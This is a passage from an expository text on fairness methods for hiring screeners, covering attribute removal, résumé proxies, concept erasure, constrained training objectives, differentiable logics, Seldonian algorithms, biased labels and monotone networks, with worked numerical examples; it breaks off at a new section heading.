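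In logistic regression, sex changes the predicted probability most for these borderline candidates, because the model adds a fixed amount for sex to the logarithm of the odds. An amount that raises a probability from 90% to 95% also raises one from 50% to 68%, so a correction that looks modest for strong candidates decides the outcome for many borderline ones.

Höltgen and Oliver show this with New York census data, predicting who earns at least $50,000. A logistic regression on education and sex gave a positive prediction to 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. In effect, women needed a master's degree for a positive prediction, while men needed only an associate's degree, which usually takes two years. A model based on education alone gave a positive prediction to 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

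They then compared models with and without the protected attribute on two large American census data sets and one of Swiss job seekers. Leaving out the attribute reduced accuracy by less than 1% and sometimes increased it. The difference in selection rates shrank by about 15% to 80%.

Austria's employment service developed a model to decide which unemployed people should be offered job training. The model treated being a woman as lowering a person's job prospects, and it put 5% of women and 3% of men in a high-risk group that would get no training. Officials defended it as a reflection of people's real chances. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from the Swiss data. One of their models put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group when it used gender, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it did not. Without gender, it ranked people by risk almost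 as well.

These results are consistent with the simulation. In the national income data, the full model's weight on sex counted against women, so deletion should narrow the gap. In the simulation, it counted against men. An employer can find out which case applies by fitting its model with and without sex, but this requires knowing its applicants' sex. Höltgen and Oliver recommend trying both and say that blindness is not enough to make a model fair. For race in the census data, deletion reduced the gap by only about 20%.

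### What an anonymous résumé gives away

Language models read the whole résumé, so the developer has no short list of columns to check. Many earlier studies changed the applicant's name, which an employer can remove. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the information that remains in the résumé after the name is removed.

Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a neutral résumé, without a name, for each. They then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, leaving the qualifications unchanged. The variants represented Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women, with five versions for each of the eight groups. A Malay man's résumé might list Malay, the martial art silat and volunteering at a mosque. They gave all 4,100 résumés, including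 the neutral originals, to 18 language models.

Tan and colleagues asked models to guess the applicant's background, and the models were nearly always right. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and is seldom wrong when it assigns someone to that group. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also removed the clues one kind at a time.

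| Clues left on the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Ethnicity depends on one strong proxy, the languages listed on the résumé. Languages were the last clue removed, so the row above 0.13 shows that they are enough to predict ethnicity by themselves, while 0.13 is the result with no clues left. Gender is closer to the five-item example, since no single clue is enough to predict it and each additional one helps.

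Tan and colleagues measured the effect on hiring in two ways. In the first, a model chose between a variant and its neutral original. The additions have nothing to do with the job, so a variant should win half the time. Most variants won more often, and some groups gained more than others. In jobs where neither men nor women predominate, the Chinese variants won 64.8% of the time, the Caucasian 60.8%, the Malay 59.3% and the Indian 58.0%. Across all jobs, the gap between a model's most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

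In the second test, a model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for the job. All 41 résumés for a job should tie, so every group should have a rate of 100%. The average rate was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 points. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the first test, and Malay women did worst in the second.

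Asking models to give reasons before deciding did not reliably help. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tests, but some models improved while others got worse, and none of the changes was statistically significant in either direction.

A model might favour a robotics club because it suggests technical skill, without inferring anything about ethnicity. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the first test on four models with résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the jobs required a particular language. The Chinese version still won most often with all four models, although the gap between groups ranged from less than 1 point to 13 points. This makes job skills an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but it doesn't prove that the models infer ethnicity and then act on it, since they could simply favour Mandarin.

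The clues were deliberately stereotyped. Thirty-two human volunteers who saw all of them also identified the ethnicity correctly whenever they were willing to guess. A real applicant may list one ambiguous hobby and no languages, so the figures measure how models respond to strong clues and are weak evidence of how much discrimination occurs in actual hiring.

Yu and colleagues used more typical résumés to find out which features protected attributes act through. Their PopResume data set contains about 60,900 résumés that follow American population statistics for five occupations, so education, experience, names and addresses vary with sex and race roughly as they do in the population. For 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format, they estimated the attribute's direct effect and its effects through qualifications and through proxies (names and addresses).

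Both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect in 53 of the 120 cases. Only six cases showed an effect through qualifications alone, and another six through proxies alone. An employer therefore usually can't attribute a disparity to only one of them. A direct effect also appeared in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé neither stated the attribute nor included a photograph. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model inferred the attribute and used it.

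The parts can also offset each other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored text résumés for accountants, men came out 1.1 points ahead overall. The direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points and qualifications favoured them by 2.0, but names and addresses favoured women by 6.2. The separate figures are less reliable than the total because the calculation sorts first names into male, female and neutral, and states into four regions. If a model reacts to finer differences between names, some of that effect may be counted as direct.

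### Erasing the attribute from a representation

A model that reads text first converts it into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its output from that list. Developers can try to alter these numbers so that nobody can recover the protected attribute from them, instead of looking for proxies in the résumé.

Developers can use adversarial training to try to remove information about sex from a model's internal representation. They train a second network to predict sex from the representation, and train the main model to do its job while making that prediction fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) says that the removal is often incomplete and the training difficult. The main model only has to make the second network fail, so a new classifier may still be able to predict sex from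 the representation.

Iterative projection edits the main model's representations without changing the model itself. Developers train a linear classifier to predict sex from the representations, find the direction the classifier relies on, and remove all variation along that direction. They then train another classifier on the edited representations and repeat the process until linear classifiers predict sex no better than chance.

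LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the formula as

r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

E is an applicant's representation, μ is the average representation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. P then picks out the part along the one direction in which the averages for men and women differ, and the formula undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the representations least, measured by squared distance.

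The method guarantees only that the averages are equal. This is equivalent to guaranteeing that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of sex can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives everybody the same answer. The usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex. The guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the formula, but the averages may differ for new applicants.

Much information about sex can survive LEACE. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so LEACE changes nothing and a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing about sex. But squaring the number reveals every applicant's sex. Even the rule "above 0.5 means a woman" is right for 75% of people if the groups are equal in size, because LEACE's guarantee covers expected loss, not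 the share of correct guesses.

Neural networks can find such patterns. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors still recover the attribute after closed-form linear erasure, and describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Akbari and colleagues tested several earlier methods, including iterative projection and adversarial training but not LEACE, on short biographies labelled with profession and gender. After the most effective of these, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the set-up. Their method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. It brought the classifiers they tried close to chance at identifying gender. It also made profession harder to predict, but less so with representations from more capable language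 models.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds a guarantee against nonlinear predictors. The method trains one network to produce an erased representation and another to rebuild the original from the erased version plus the person's sex. If the second network rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased version is independent of sex, the erased version has lost the information about sex and kept everything else. Training may not reach this ideal. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of sex. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that complete erasure and complete preservation are otherwise incompatible. The assumption fails for experience if men in the applicant pool have more of it than women.

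He and colleagues prove a related limit for linear erasure. In the earlier pool of applicants, 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified. Suppose a linear score computed after erasure averages q for qualified people and u for unqualified people, whatever their sex. Men then average 0.5q + 0.5u and women 0.3q + 0.7u. Erasure makes these averages equal, so q must equal u, and the score no longer separates qualified from unqualified applicants on average. A score that still separates them must give men and women with the same qualifications different average scores. For example, if qualified applicants score 10 points more than unqualified ones of the same sex, women need an extra 2 points on average to match the men's overall average. Information about sex therefore remains among people with the same qualifications. He and colleagues found such information after LEACE in all four image models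 they tested on photographs of faces, though they did not test résumés.

An alternative to LEACE equalises the groups' averages separately among qualified and unqualified people. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier lost with LEACE. Using it for a hiring screener would require reliable records of which past applicants were qualified.

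## How is a constraint written into the training objective?

Developers can also leave the features and representations alone and change what training aims for. Write θ for the screener's parameters and f(θ) for its average loss on past applicants. Let g(θ) measure how far the screener departs from a rule, for example the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Let ε be the largest gap allowed, say 5 percentage points. The constrained problem is

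minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε

A screener with a gap of 6 points is not a solution to this problem, however accurate it is.

### Fixed penalties

Developers often replace the constrained problem with an easier one. They add the gap to the loss with a fixed weight c and minimise

f(θ) + c × g(θ)

Ordinary training software can do this, but the limit of 5 points no longer appears in the objective. The developers pick a value of c, train the model, check the resulting gap, and try again with another value. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for a rule that must hold. In one experiment, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, the search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. They add that lowering c relaxes the rule but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising ε from 5 points to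 8 is a visible change.

Penalty weights are harder to set when there are several rules. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) observe in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that penalties can interact in unexpected ways, while a limit keeps the same meaning regardless of how many others are added.

For some problems, no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, where x lies between 0 and π/2. Here, cos x can represent the screener's error and sin x its gap. As x rises, the error falls from 1 to 0 and the gap grows from 0 to 1, so the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the gap reaches 0.5 and the error is 0.87.

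The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. Its values at three points are:

| Weight c | x = 0 | x = π/6 | x = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 |

The sum is concave, meaning that its graph is an arch, so its lowest value is always at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where it would be without the rule. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which removes the gap but leaves the error as high as it can be. With c = 0.577, the slopes of the two terms cancel at π/6, but the sum is highest there.

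The penalty fails here because of the shape of the trade-off between error and gap. Plotting error against gap gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum can find only points that a straight line can touch from below. If the error for a gap of s were (1 − s)² instead, the curve would bend toward the origin, and a weight of 1 would give exactly s = 0.5. The example proves that a penalty can fail, but not that the trade-off for a real hiring screener has this shape. Developers can't easily check, because they would have to solve the constrained problem first.

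### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method turns the weight into a variable, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ(g(θ) − ε)

Training looks for the θ that minimises the largest value L can take over all λ ≥ 0. If the gap exceeds the limit, a larger λ makes L as large as you like, so no such θ can be the minimum. If the gap is within the limit, the largest value is f(θ) itself. The solutions are therefore those of the constrained problem. The usual algorithm alternates two updates:

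λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(θ) − ε))

θ ← θ − α × (slope of f + λg with respect to θ)

The step sizes η and α are small positive numbers. With a gap of 12 points, a limit of 5 points and η = 0.1, one step raises λ by 0.007. The multiplier rises while the gap is above the limit and falls while it is below. Setting η = 0 gives a fixed penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the penalty and Lagrangian methods on a task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none reached the target exactly. Of the penalties that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method, using the same 20 values as its step size η, reached the target with 15 of them, at 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty, so the result is about how much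 tuning each method needs.

The plain updates don't settle at π/6 in the cosine example either, because for any fixed λ the sum is still an arch and each step moves x down one of its sides. In other problems they oscillate, and the model moves in and out of compliance. One remedy, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds the square of the violation to the objective. In the example, the term (k/2)(sin x − 0.5)² with k above about 1.54 turns the top of the arch into a local minimum. A second remedy, PI control, adds a multiple of the latest change in g to the multiplier update, which damps the multiplier's growth when the violation is already shrinking. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that with simple gradient steps the two remedies converge to the same solutions. With enough damping, PI control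 found the right x at every limit tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Ramirez and colleagues also present the arguments for penalties: they suit preferences with no clear threshold, work with existing software, and often give an acceptable result after moderate tuning. They reply that Lagrangian training can use much of the same software, with 5% extra running time in one test and under 2% in another, and that an acceptable trade-off doesn't necessarily meet a requirement. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when each step estimates the violation from a small batch of applicants, and that a constraint met in training may fail on new data. Penalties don't solve the problem with new data, but a fixed penalty weight avoids the oscillation that a changing multiplier causes, so the reply is less convincing on that point.

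No method has become standard for training neural networks under constraints. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They also compare three recent algorithms, which nobody had implemented before, on a benchmark they built from US census data.

### Limits on selection rates

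Updating θ requires the slope of g, but a selection rate has no useful slope. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the scores slightly, but usually none of them crosses the threshold, so the rate stays flat except where a score does cross and the rate jumps.

A common solution is to use a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the rate, such as the average score. But a screener can satisfy the surrogate and still break the rule. Suppose half the men score 0.6 and half score 0.4, while a quarter of the women score 0.8 and the rest score 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, but a screener with a threshold of 0.5 passes 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

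Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the two updates needs a slope. The update for λ only needs to know how large the violation is, and a program can count that. Write v(θ) for the true violation, g(θ) − ε, and ṽ(θ) for a smooth stand-in that is never smaller. Their proxy-Lagrangian method is a game between two players:

- the first chooses θ to minimise λ₀f(θ) + λ₁ṽ(θ);
- the second chooses the weights λ₀ and λ₁, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to maximise λ₁v(θ).

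If the true rates break the rule, the second player shifts weight to λ₁. If they satisfy it, the player shifts the weight back to λ₀, the multiplier on accuracy. The surrogate gives a direction for changing the parameters, and the true rates determine how much weight that direction gets.

Such a game may have no stable pair of choices, because each player's adjustment can give the other a reason to change, and play can cycle. A stable outcome does exist if the players can randomise, so the method keeps the models from many rounds and picks one at random for each applicant. In the cosine example, a coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 has an average gap of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average error of 0.5, well below the 0.87 at π/6. The error is lower because the trade-off curve bulges upward, and averaging the two models gives a point on the straight line beneath it. Cotter and colleagues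 also prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, so two models are enough for a single limit. These guarantees assume a near-perfect optimiser, but practical training uses ordinary gradient steps instead.

Whether developers state the limit as a ratio or a difference also matters. If each group's false-positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate. An overall rate of 4% leaves 1 percentage point of slack, while 20% leaves 5. Cotter and colleagues found that limits on differences usually work better than limits on ratios.

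*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids slopes of the rate by turning the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which different mistakes have different penalties. Suppose the constraint is demographic parity, there are equal numbers of men and women, and the current screener passes too many men. The method adds an amount δ to the penalty for interviewing any man and subtracts δ for any woman. With δ = 0.2, a man whose chance of being qualified is p has an average penalty of (1 − p) + 0.2 if interviewed and p if rejected, so interviewing him is better only if p is above 0.6. For a woman the cut-off is 0.4. The algorithm trains a model with these penalties, measures the gap, adjusts δ and trains again. It stops when the average over all rounds is close enough to optimal, and it also returns a random mixture.

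The method requires data on applicants' sex during training but not when the screener is in use. If the screener does not receive sex, an applicant whose other features make them 84% likely to be a man faces an average adjustment of 0.2 × (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.136, and so has a cut-off of 0.57. An applicant who is 84% likely to be a woman has a cut-off of 0.43. Training therefore rewards the model for using proxies, this time in women's favour. The result satisfies attribute invariance but would probably disappoint an employer who wanted sex to play no part.

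Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on four data sets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or beat earlier methods, and on most of the data nearly all methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, notes that users need to read the documentation carefully, because in the AIF360 toolkit the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the user sets. In Agarwal and colleagues' formulation, the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. With a limit of 5 points and an overall rate of 40%, men can have a rate of 45% and women 35%, a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

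A random mixture is awkward for hiring because the same application can pass one day and fail the next. The limit also holds only on average over the draws, so an employer that draws one model and uses it for everyone may break it. *FIFA* (2022) points out that the mixture also requires storing every intermediate model. As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues try a range of values of δ and keep the best single model. This did almost as well on test data, but it takes too much computation when there are many groups.

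### Rules written in logic

A rule such as "no applicant without a nursing licence scores above 0.5" is easier to state in logic than as a rate. A differentiable logic translates the formula into a number that training can lower. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these logics in one program. In DL2, one of the first designed for neural networks, the number is 0 if the formula is true and positive if it is false. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), so an unlicensed applicant with a score of 0.62 adds 0.12 to the loss. DL2 adds the numbers for two conditions joined by "and", because the sum is zero only if both numbers are, and multiplies them for "or", because the product is zero if either number is.

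The rule must hold for every input in a stated set, so at each training step the program searches for the worst violation. It starts from an application in the set and gradually changes it in the direction that increases the violation, within bounds such as 0 to 50 years of experience. Training then adds the worst violation it found, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss. As a penalty, this has the drawbacks already described.

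Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses probabilities instead. It treats each output as the probability of a yes, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that independently drawn answers would satisfy the formula. The loss can be low even when the actual decisions break the rule. Suppose an employer may interview at most nine of ten applicants, and the screener gives each a score of 0.6. Independent draws would break the rule only if all ten came out as yes, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The loss is therefore about 0.006, but a threshold of 0.5 passes all ten applicants and breaks the rule.

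A low loss implies that a model satisfies the rule only if there is a threshold at or below which every model obeys the formula on all the inputs the rule covers. For DL2 and a single input, that threshold is exactly zero. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the loss is never exactly zero in practice. A small average loss doesn't rule out violations either. If a model breaks the rule by 0.3 for one applicant in 1,000 and obeys it for the others, the average is 0.0003.

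Their alternative, quantitative linear logic or QLL, lets the number go below zero. A comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, so a score of 0.3 against a limit of 0.5 gives −0.2, and training can tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one. "And" and "or" become smooth versions of the maximum and minimum:

a and b: (1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

a or b: −(1/p) × ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

As p grows, the smooth "and" and "or" approach the true maximum and minimum, and in that limit a formula is true exactly when its value is at most zero. At finite p, the smooth "and" is never below the maximum, so a value of at most zero still guarantees that every part holds. The smooth "or" can be below zero even when no alternative holds. For example, if two alternatives each fail by 0.1 and p = 5, its value is −0.04. At this p, a single "or" of two alternatives needs a value of −0.14 or lower to guarantee that at least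 one holds.

Capucci and colleagues prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the formula can be proved in their logic, so a loss of 0.12, for example, means the formula can be proved to degree 0.89. The theorem covers a single input or a finite list of inputs, but not a statement about all applicants in a continuous range, for which training still relies on the search.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, ran a verifier on the trained networks, which showed how much the search misses. One rule required that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit never change the network's answer. The table gives averages over five training runs. Gödel logic and STL are two other differentiable logics.

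| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Search found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

With Gödel logic, the search found no violations near the image in 95% of cases, but the verifier found violations near almost every image it checked. One likely reason is that the loss goes flat once the rule holds at the current input, so the search has no direction to follow. QLL did much better, but its proof rate varied widely between runs. On a harder rule about the faces of dice, its proof rate was only 15%, compared with 6% for training without any logic. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative, and they have no bound that would let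 a developer infer from the loss that the rule holds.

Vehicle, a specification language, addresses the mismatch between the rule used in training and the one a verifier checks. The developer writes the rule once, and the Vehicle compiler turns it into a loss for training, queries for a verifier and code for a theorem prover. Capucci and colleagues show that a developer can define QLL in Vehicle.

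### New applicants

A constraint in the training objective usually applies only to the applicants in the training data. A large network can fit these data so closely that it reproduces every past decision. It then satisfies equalized odds perfectly on the training data but may violate it for other applicants.

For models that are less able to memorise, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation among new applicants from the same pool exceeds the chosen limit by no more than a margin that shrinks as the groups grow. For most kinds of model, each group's part of the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. With 10,000 men and 400 women in the data, the women's part is five times the men's. The group that a constraint is meant to protect is often the smaller one, so the constraint is often less certain to hold for that group.

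Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, build the uncertainty into the requirement. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an early version of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2019, put the constraint on the training algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from them, and δ is the accepted risk of a bad model, for example 5%. The algorithm usually splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate model and the second to compute an upper bound on the candidate's true violation, a step called the safety test. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

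Suppose the limit on the gap is 10 points and the developers hold out data on 2,000 men and 2,000 women. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the true gap exceeds the observed one by more than 3.9 points. A candidate model with an observed gap of 5 points passes, and one with 7 fails. With only 200 of each, the margin is 12.2 points, so even a model with no observed gap fails.

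The held-out data must play no part in choosing the candidate, because a model selected for looking fair on some data will look fairer on that data than it is. Developers also lose the guarantee if they keep submitting new candidates until one passes. If 20 unfair candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

"No Solution Found" is a legitimate answer when the constraints contradict each other or the data are too few. But *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that an algorithm could satisfy the formula by never returning a model. It therefore also requires the chance of finding a fair model, if one exists, to approach 1 as the data grow. Another weakness is that the formula limits how often the algorithm returns a bad model, but not the share of returned models that are bad. If all the candidates are unfair, the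 algorithm may still return one up to 5% of the time, and every model it returns will be unfair.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In simulated diabetes treatment, an algorithm that merely penalised dangerously low blood sugar often chose insulin doses that made such episodes more common. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such doses in 200 trials.

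*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies this design to agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. Its algorithm returns no solution if none of the available strategies passes the safety test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. An employer that buys a finished screener could use the safety test only to accept or reject the product.

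Like any statistical certificate, these guarantees can fail when the applicant population changes, and the effect depends on the rule. Suppose a screener passes 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants of both sexes. If the share of women who are qualified rises from 30% to 50%, and qualified women's applications look the same as before, the screener still satisfies equalized odds. But the same change can make a screener built for demographic parity violate its rule. If it passes 90% of qualified women and a third of unqualified ones, it passes 50% of women before the change, matching the rate for men, and 62% afterwards.

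### When the labels are biased

Collecting more data from the same source does not help if past decisions were discriminatory and the constraint treats them as correct. Ordinary hiring records don't show how large this problem is. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, instead used data from an experiment in which economists had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been equal, but employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

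Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks and let each model pass the top 16% of applicants. To make the models fairer, they used the common method of deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false-positive rates, counting applicants without a callback as unqualified.

The random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) seemed to favour older applicants slightly when measured against the employers' actual decisions, with a false-positive rate 3.1 points higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Sariola and colleagues then corrected the test labels by estimating how much age had affected each callback and changing decisions in both groups until the callback rates were equal. Against the corrected labels, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2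 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5 points.

A smaller example of theirs shows why the reversal happens. Among 100 younger and 100 older applicants without callbacks, a model passes 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose that 20 of the older applicants deserved a callback and that the model had passed 15 of them. Those 15 had counted as mistakes in favour of older people but were correct decisions, so the older group's false-positive rate drops from 20% to 5 out of 80, or 6%. Suppose also that 20 younger applicants got callbacks they should not have had, and that the model passed 15 of them. The younger group's rate then rises from 30% to 45 out of 120, or 38%, and the gap grows to 31 points.

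Samples like those an employer would have can make the error worse. Sariola and colleagues removed résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network then seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it favoured younger ones by 27 points.

The study tested resampling rather than a constrained loss, but an equalized-odds constraint computed from the original callbacks would target the same misleading figure. The corrected labels are estimates. When the researchers corrected the training data as well, the random forest's gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, but the labels used to judge it came from the same procedure, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, scoring below 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is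 chance. The change of sign is the stronger finding because it depends only on the experiment's basic premise that age was irrelevant to merit.

An employer without such an experiment can limit selection rates, which it can measure without knowing who was qualified. But the model will still learn from the old decisions whom to prefer within each group. When labels are unreliable, Cotter and colleagues suggest adding a constraint that requires a minimum accuracy, such as 70%, on a small set of examples that experts have labelled more carefully. For hiring, these could be past applications that a panel reassesses with ages and names removed, although the panel would still see the clues in the rest of the résumé.

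## Can a model be built so that it cannot violate a constraint?

A model trained with a constraint in its objective can still violate that constraint, as Flinkow and colleagues found when they ran a verifier on their trained networks. Developers can instead choose a form of model that obeys the rule at every parameter setting, so that training can only produce models that obey it.

The simplest such design leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs. This guarantees attribute invariance for every possible applicant, whatever weights training produces, but the model can still use proxies for the attribute.

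### Monotone networks

A screening model can learn to penalise merit. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, illustrate this with a résumé scorer that sometimes lowers a candidate's score for having more experience, partly because the training examples discriminate against older people and partly because of overfitting. They found the same fault in a neural network trained on 19,064 real records to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and a law school admission test. Among students with an admission test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5.

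A model f is monotone in experience z if more experience never lowers the score while the other features x stay the same:

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to build a network whose output cannot fall when an input rises. No weight is negative, and every unit applies a function that never falls as its input rises, such as max(0, x). To keep the weights non-negative, training adjusts numbers that may be positive or negative, and the network uses their absolute values as weights. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces the idea to 1993 and explains how to restrict only some inputs. The unrestricted inputs may have negative weights in the first layer, but all weights in later layers must be non-negative.

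Take a small network with two inputs, years of experience e and number of previous employers j. Only experience has to be monotone. Suppose training has produced these units, with a raw weight of −2 on the second:

h₁ = max(0, e − 3j)

h₂ = max(0, e + j − 8)

score = h₁ + |−2| × h₂

| e | j | h₁ | h₂ | Score with weight −2 | Score with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 12 |
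| 11 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −9 | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −12 | 12 |

An eleventh year of experience lowers the applicant's score by one point with the raw weight, but raises it by three with the absolute value. Experience then has a weight of 1 in both hidden units, so more experience can only raise their outputs or leave them unchanged. The last layer adds these outputs with positive weights, so more experience cannot lower the score of any applicant, including kinds of applicant that never appeared in the training data. The number of employers is unconstrained and can still move the score either way. Here, a third employer lowers the score and a fourth raises it again.

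With non-negative weights and max(0, x), this network can produce only convex curves, in which each further year adds at least as much as the one before. With two previous employers, for example, the score stays at zero up to six years and then rises by 3 points for every further year. An employer who thinks the third year matters more than the twentieth can't use such a network. Using min(0, x) in some layers removes this restriction. For example, 10 + min(0, e − 10) rises until the tenth year and then stays flat. Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers that alternate between the two functions are enough to match any monotone function at any finite number of points.

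Requiring monotonicity does not necessarily reduce accuracy. On the law school data, Wang and Gupta's constrained model had a test accuracy of 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for both the same kind of model without constraints and the neural network.

The guarantee compares applicants who are identical in every other respect, so it constrains group averages only weakly. Suppose a score must never be lower for an applicant from a poor school than for an otherwise identical one from a rich school. Applicants with high test results get 0.9 if they come from a poor school and 0.8 if they come from a rich one, and those with low results get 0.3 and 0.2. If 80% of the rich schools' applicants have high results but only 20% of the poor schools' do, the average score is 0.68 for rich schools and 0.42 for poor ones. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this reversal, but it is loose when the groups differ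 a lot. In this example, it allows the rich schools' average to be up to four times the poor schools' average.

### Restricting the output

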